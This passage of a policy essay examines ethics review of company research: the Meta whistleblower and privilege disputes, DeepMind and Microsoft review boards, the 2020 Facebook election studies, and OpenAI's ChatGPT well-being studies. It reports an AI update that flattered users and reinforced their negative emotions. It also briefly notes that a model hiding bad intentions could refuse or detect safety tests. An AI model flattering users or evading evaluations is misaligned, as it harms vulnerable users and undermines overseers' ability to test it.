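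Sattizahn's research had found that virtual reality caused some users, particularly women, emotional and psychological harm. According to Sattizahn, a lawyer then told him to remove every survey question about emotion or psychological well-being. When he objected, she replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." Facebook had said in 2014 that research on emotion needed extra review to protect participants, but in his account the review protected the company by keeping it from learning how its users felt.

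Meta disputes this. In their questions to Sattizahn, senators cited the company's position that lawyers could not approve or reject research projects and never edited results. They also cited its figure of almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality that it had approved since 2022. Sattizahn replied that he and the other whistleblowers did many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions he describes. The figure shows that Meta allowed a good deal of research on these subjects, but it leaves out the studies the company refused and can't show whether lawyers changed the ones that went ahead.

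Sattizahn's complaint is about legal review, which may have been separate from the ethics group that Jackman described in 2016. The group included people with legal experience, but that does not make it responsible for what the company's lawyers did later. Jackman's account is ten years old, and Meta may have changed the process since. Still, an ethics group's approval would have been worth less if a lawyer could later remove the questions that made a study useful.

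Lawsuits over harm to teenagers have produced some evidence for his account. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised employees to change internal research on teenagers' mental health to reduce the company's legal liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). The judge did not decide whether employees had followed the advice. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* quotes some of the words at issue, including "remove" and "block", and Meta's reply that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed."

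In August 2026, a federal jury in California saw an internal chat from July 2023 in which Instagram staff complained that lawyers were editing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and another executive. The chat was shown at a trial in which states accused Meta of misleading the public about the safety of Facebook and Instagram. MLex (2026) reports that the lawyers had removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the rate of adults, and content about bullying, suicide and self-harm at 1.5 times the rate. One team member passed on a lawyer's instruction to get the slides "buttoned up" so that they would create no litigation risk for the executives.

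Mosseri testified that he had not known about this and had never encouraged people to bring him less information. Francesco Fogu, a design director who took part in the chat, agreed that the lawyers had made significant changes. But he said his team made sure anything removed from the start of the presentation appeared later, and that the meeting led Meta to create Teen Accounts, a set of protections for young users.

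The chat is stronger evidence for Sattizahn's claim that lawyers edited findings than for his claim that they blocked studies. It is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that lawyers never edit results, unless Meta meant only research reports and not slides based on them. States were already investigating the company at the time, so the lawyers had an obvious reason to be careful. Fogu's testimony suggests that executives could still act on a problem after lawyers had edited the slides, though it doesn't show that the executives saw all the figures.

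Courts have disagreed about how much of this material outsiders may see. Attorney-client privilege normally keeps legal advice secret, but not if the advice furthers a crime or fraud. The Washington judge relied on that exception, and in July 2026 an appeals court refused to overturn the decision because it saw no clear and indisputable error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had asked for a reversal. Federal judges in California refused to apply the exception to certain Meta documents in January (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*) and again in June (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*).

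The judge at the California trial, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, reasoned differently. She refused to bar Sattizahn from testifying about his dealings with lawyers, though she doubted that his work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media. The Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reported that she considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice, which privilege does not protect.

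Her view matters for any internal board because Polonetsky and colleagues expected boards to protect people partly by leaving records that regulators could examine. If privilege covers what lawyers say about a study, a company can keep much of that record secret by putting lawyers in charge of the review. If it does not, the lawyers have more reason to stop researchers from writing down harmful findings. In the 2023 chat, one of the Instagram employees guessed that the lawyers did not want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify.

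## Research review at other companies and the evidence on whether it works

Rey Junco complained that Facebook could fire everyone on its review board. Other research projects have involved outsiders. Google DeepMind has academics on its in-house committee. OpenAI used a commercial IRB, which reviews studies for a fee. In 2020, Meta let university researchers lead a set of experiments on its users.

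### Microsoft and Google DeepMind

Microsoft's research division set up an ethics review programme in 2013, a year before the outcry over Facebook. *Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015) describes how the division built a framework and submission system for people who do research on the web. The programme offers training, advice and reviews to teams doing academic research, according to Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB*. It also supports an IRB that has been registered with HHS since 2017.

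The word "academic" limits the programme considerably. If Microsoft researchers compared two ways of showing health advice in search results and planned to publish the results, the programme would presumably cover the study. A product team that ran the same comparison to improve the search engine might not need review.

The Common Rule requires a review board to have an outside member and the power to refuse a study, but only for research the rule covers. Microsoft can decide how far to follow these requirements for its other research. Its page on the programme does not list the board's members or decisions, so readers can't tell how often the board turns a study down.

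The Common Rule often exempts research on existing datasets. Microsoft Research also gives its researchers a list of questions about such datasets, *Dataset Reflection Questions* (2025), which is meant to make them think about the possible effects of using a dataset and includes a reminder to consult the IRB as appropriate. The questions might reveal a problem like the one with New York's taxi records, but only if the researcher who wants the data notices it.

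Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee is closer to what Junco asked for. The company runs the committee, but outside academics staff and chair it, according to *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024). The committee approved the paper's experiment, in which 4,952 people recruited online gave informed consent and played games in groups of four.

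The committee has also reviewed studies with fairly small risks. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), participants looked at photographs from wildlife cameras. The researchers warned them that they might see predators with their prey, and told them they could decline without penalty. In *Recourse for reclamation* (2024), 30 DeepMind staff tried a chatbot with an adjustable filter on its output. The committee gave that study a "favorable opinion", the usual term for approval among British ethics committees. Staff volunteers deserve some care because an employee may find it awkward to turn down a colleague.

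An academic with a job elsewhere has less to lose by rejecting a study than Facebook's reviewers did. But DeepMind presumably still chooses the members and could replace them, and the ethics statements in published papers only cover studies that went ahead. The participants in all three studies had also signed up for research, so these cases provide no evidence about how Google reviews an A/B test on people who are just using one of its products.

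### The 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected people's politics. Some participants stopped using their accounts for a while, and others saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told Hendrix that the academics sought approval from their own universities' IRBs and from a private IRB firm (*Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, 2023). *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) notes that the participants had consented.

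One of the experiments closely resembled the emotional contagion study. For three months, Facebook showed some participants fewer posts from friends, groups and pages that shared their political leanings. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these participants saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable effect on political attitudes in the final sample of 23,377 people.

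Unlike the people in the 2012 experiment, these participants had agreed to be in a study and could withdraw. They did not know which group they were in, so asking for consent did not ruin the experiment. But it probably affected who took part. Participants used Facebook more than the average user, and the researchers had to weight the survey results to make them more representative.

Ethical concerns also limited what the researchers could learn from the experiment. Earlier research had linked like-minded content to polarised attitudes, so they reduced the amount in participants' feeds rather than increasing it. They acknowledge that increasing it might have had a larger effect. The experiment therefore did not test whether a more one-sided feed would make people more extreme, as many critics of social media fear.

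Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, observed more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He judged the research rigorous and ethical, but called it "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model for other projects. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over study designs, analysis and the wording of the papers. But Meta paid for the research, kept the raw data on individual users, could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and would not let the academics invent new features to test.

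Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout." Wagner's account makes it hard to accept that their independence was full. Meta turned down one team's request for data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

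The academics had some influence over the company. Meta wanted to release a favourable statement by Nick Clegg, a senior executive, about the results before the papers came out, but held it back when the academics objected.

Wagner questions what the public could learn from the project more than how it treated its participants. An IRB could refuse an experiment that put people at risk, but it could not make Meta allow one that might embarrass the company. The reviews also did not cover the ordinary changes Meta was making to everyone else's feed.

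### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of whether people become lonely or emotionally dependent when they use ChatGPT. One was a randomized trial and the other analysed what existing users had said to the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI and MIT jointly obtained approval for the trial from WCG, a commercial IRB.

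For the trial, researchers enrolled 2,539 adults and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some typed, while others talked to a version with either a neutral or a more emotionally engaging voice. Participants gave explicit consent and received $100 if they completed the study. The researchers included mental health resources in the consent form and at the end of every survey, and watched for extreme use. OpenAI removed any identifying details it found in the conversations before passing them to MIT.

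These were sensible protections for a trial that might have made some people lonelier. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, though the trial could not show that heavy use was the cause. The results cover only the 981 people who completed the trial and leave out 1,558 others, some of whom may have dropped out because the chatbot was upsetting them.

For the other study, OpenAI's software searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of loneliness, vulnerability and emotional dependence. It also tracked about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature over three months, linking the results to their accounts. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report that nobody read these conversations and that the study stored only the categories the software assigned. They write that the work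 followed OpenAI's user data policy, and mention IRB approval only for the trial.

Facebook had also relied on its data policy, and in both cases the company's own staff analysed the user data. The MIT researchers advised on the survey questions.

The risk was much lower this time, because OpenAI did not change what anyone saw. An IRB might well have waived consent. But people who tell a chatbot that they are lonely may not expect the company to classify their messages for research. The study is therefore a plausible example of the non-contextual data use that Polonetsky and colleagues wanted boards to review, and a rule limited to experiments would not have covered it.

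Phang and colleagues also argue that a company should tell users about any experiment on their emotional well-being and let them opt in. Facebook made no such promise in 2014. The protection this would give users depends on which tests OpenAI counts as experiments on well-being, and the paper gives no general rule for which studies go to a board.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had A/B tested the update on a small number of users, who had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and withdrew it a few days later. It acknowledged that the model had sometimes reinforced people's negative emotions.

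OpenAI appears to have treated this as an ordinary product test. It could have affected users' moods at least as much as a change of voice in the trial, and the release reached far more people, but nobody had designed the A/B test to study emotions.

Linnet Taylor takes this concern much further in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She argues that releasing generative AI is itself an experiment on society, with no formal way to consider the harm beforehand. Some of those affected never chose to use it, such as the clients of lawyers who file briefs citing cases that a chatbot made up. Taylor wants regulators to widen the definition of experimentation to include this kind of testing. That would cover the ChatGPT update, but also almost every software release, and a board could not examine them all carefully.

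There is also a tentative proposal to review experiments on AI systems, in case some of those systems turn out to matter morally. Reviewers would look for ways to avoid needless harm, such as monitoring a model for signs of distress or telling it afterwards that an upsetting scenario was not real. Consent is harder to adapt, because a model that was hiding bad intentions could refuse the tests meant to expose them, and many safety tests only work if the model doesn't know it is being tested. One suggested compromise is to let a model refuse a small percentage of experiments. Companies could adopt the process voluntarily, and the proposal does not assume that today's models have interests that need protecting.

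### Evidence from company staff and from IRBs

The published cases describe what researchers did to protect people in studies that went ahead, so they can't show how much harm review prevented. Interviews with people who work on ethics inside technology companies give some idea of how hard it is to stop or change a project.

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people responsible for ethics at technology companies for their 2019 paper *Owning Ethics*. They found that three beliefs common in Silicon Valley shaped the work: that talented engineers can work out what is right for themselves, that technology can solve social problems, and that ethics has to fit within what the market will reward. A reviewer in that setting would find it easier to fix a flaw in a study than to object to a profitable aim.

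Sanna Ali and three co-authors found practical obstacles in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a 2023 study based on interviews with staff responsible for AI ethics. Product launches took priority, and companies rewarded what they could measure, which put ethics at a disadvantage. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships these employees depended on. People who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

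Interviews like these can't show how common the problems are, and most ethics staff do not sit on research review boards. But the interviews support Junco's point about job security. They also suggest that a board needs a fixed place in the launch process, because otherwise its influence may depend on a few people who could be moved to another team.

IRBs have existed for much longer, but there is little evidence on how well they protect people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2023 that the United States had about 2,300 boards. The HHS office that oversees them aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees boards that review trials of drugs and medical devices, inspected about 133 a year.

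GAO recommended that the Office for Human Research Protections and FDA bring experts together to find ways of measuring review boards' effectiveness. The agencies held a webinar in October 2024, summarised in *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024). The summary states that "there are no validated performance measures related to human subject protection." Holly Taylor, the bioethicist who moderated, added that nobody yet knew how to compare commercial boards with those at academic medical centres.

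Counting injuries is an unreliable way to judge how well a board reviews research. Luke Gelinas, who chairs IRB reviews at the commercial board Advarra, pointed out that people can be harmed in a well-reviewed study, and that a badly reviewed study may harm nobody. He also noted that participants often can't tell whether the board or the researchers were at fault. Injuries would be even harder to count in company experiments, because people who don't know they are in a test can't report that it harmed them.

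Another speaker presented a survey of administrators at accredited research programmes, in which 73.3% thought accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants. But only 103 of the 253 administrators replied, and they were judging a process their own institutions had chosen to go through. Penn State had measured how long approvals took and found that its staff had become faster at their part of the work while researchers had become slower at theirs. The university's speaker stressed that speed was not the same as effectiveness.

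Sending boards a fake proposal is a more direct test, and GAO did this in an undercover investigation it reported in 2009. Its investigators invented a surgical gel and sent three commercial IRBs a plan to test it on people. Two rejected the plan and one approved it. The investigators also registered a fictitious board with HHS, so registration like Microsoft's was not much evidence of quality at the time.

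Three boards are too few to show how often commercial IRBs fail, and the two rejections show that a board can turn away a paying client. The incentive is still a concern because a company that dislikes one board's decisions can take its next study elsewhere. Commercial boards also handle a growing share of drug research. GAO found that independent boards, which are not part of the institution doing the research, reviewed 48% of research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012, though they made up only about 2% of US boards. None of this shows how well such boards would judge a website test, which is very different from a drug trial.

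A technology company could use GAO's method on its own reviewers by submitting a proposal with a hidden problem, such as a playlist test that fails to exclude depressed listeners, and seeing whether they notice. Repeating this would give the company an error rate for its reviewers, which nobody currently has for IRBs in general.

### Reviewing risky changes as well as experiments

Even a board that catches every bad experiment could do harm if it leads companies to stop testing their products. Michelle Meyer's A/B illusion suggests that public opinion already discourages testing. Meyer and several co-authors looked for the effect in a 2019 paper, *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, which reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants.

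In one study, people read about a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow safety precautions when inserting catheters. Some read that the director would print the precautions on the doctors' badges, and others that he would put them on posters. A third group read that he would randomly assign patients to one method or the other to see which worked better. People objected more to the experiment than to either method, although nobody in the story knew which was better. People reacted similarly in several other settings.

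The result may not apply to every company experiment. In *Critical Condition*, Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked the worst option in it. On that view, companies are criticized for testing things that people would object to anyway. Both papers measured attitudes, so neither shows whether requiring review would lead companies to run fewer tests.

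As Meyer argues, a rule that covers only experiments gives companies a reason to skip the test. The best response is to require review based on a change's risk, whether or not the company plans to test it. A comparison of two payment pages would need no board review, but a change that might affect the moods of vulnerable people would, even if the company intended to give it to every user the next day.

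Under such a rule, OpenAI should have sent the ChatGPT update to reviewers before its general release, and they could have asked why the expert testers were uneasy. They would also have had good reason to want the A/B test, because trying a risky change on a few people exposes fewer to harm than releasing it to everyone. But the test measured whether users liked the new model, and people may well like a chatbot that flatters them, so reviewers could have asked for a measure of harm as well.

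Someone would still have to decide which changes are risky, and at Facebook the research leads did this. The company would also have to guess at the risk before it had much data. It could let small, low-risk tests go ahead and review the results before a wider release, but that would help only if the people running the tests had to report signs of harm and the board could stop the release.
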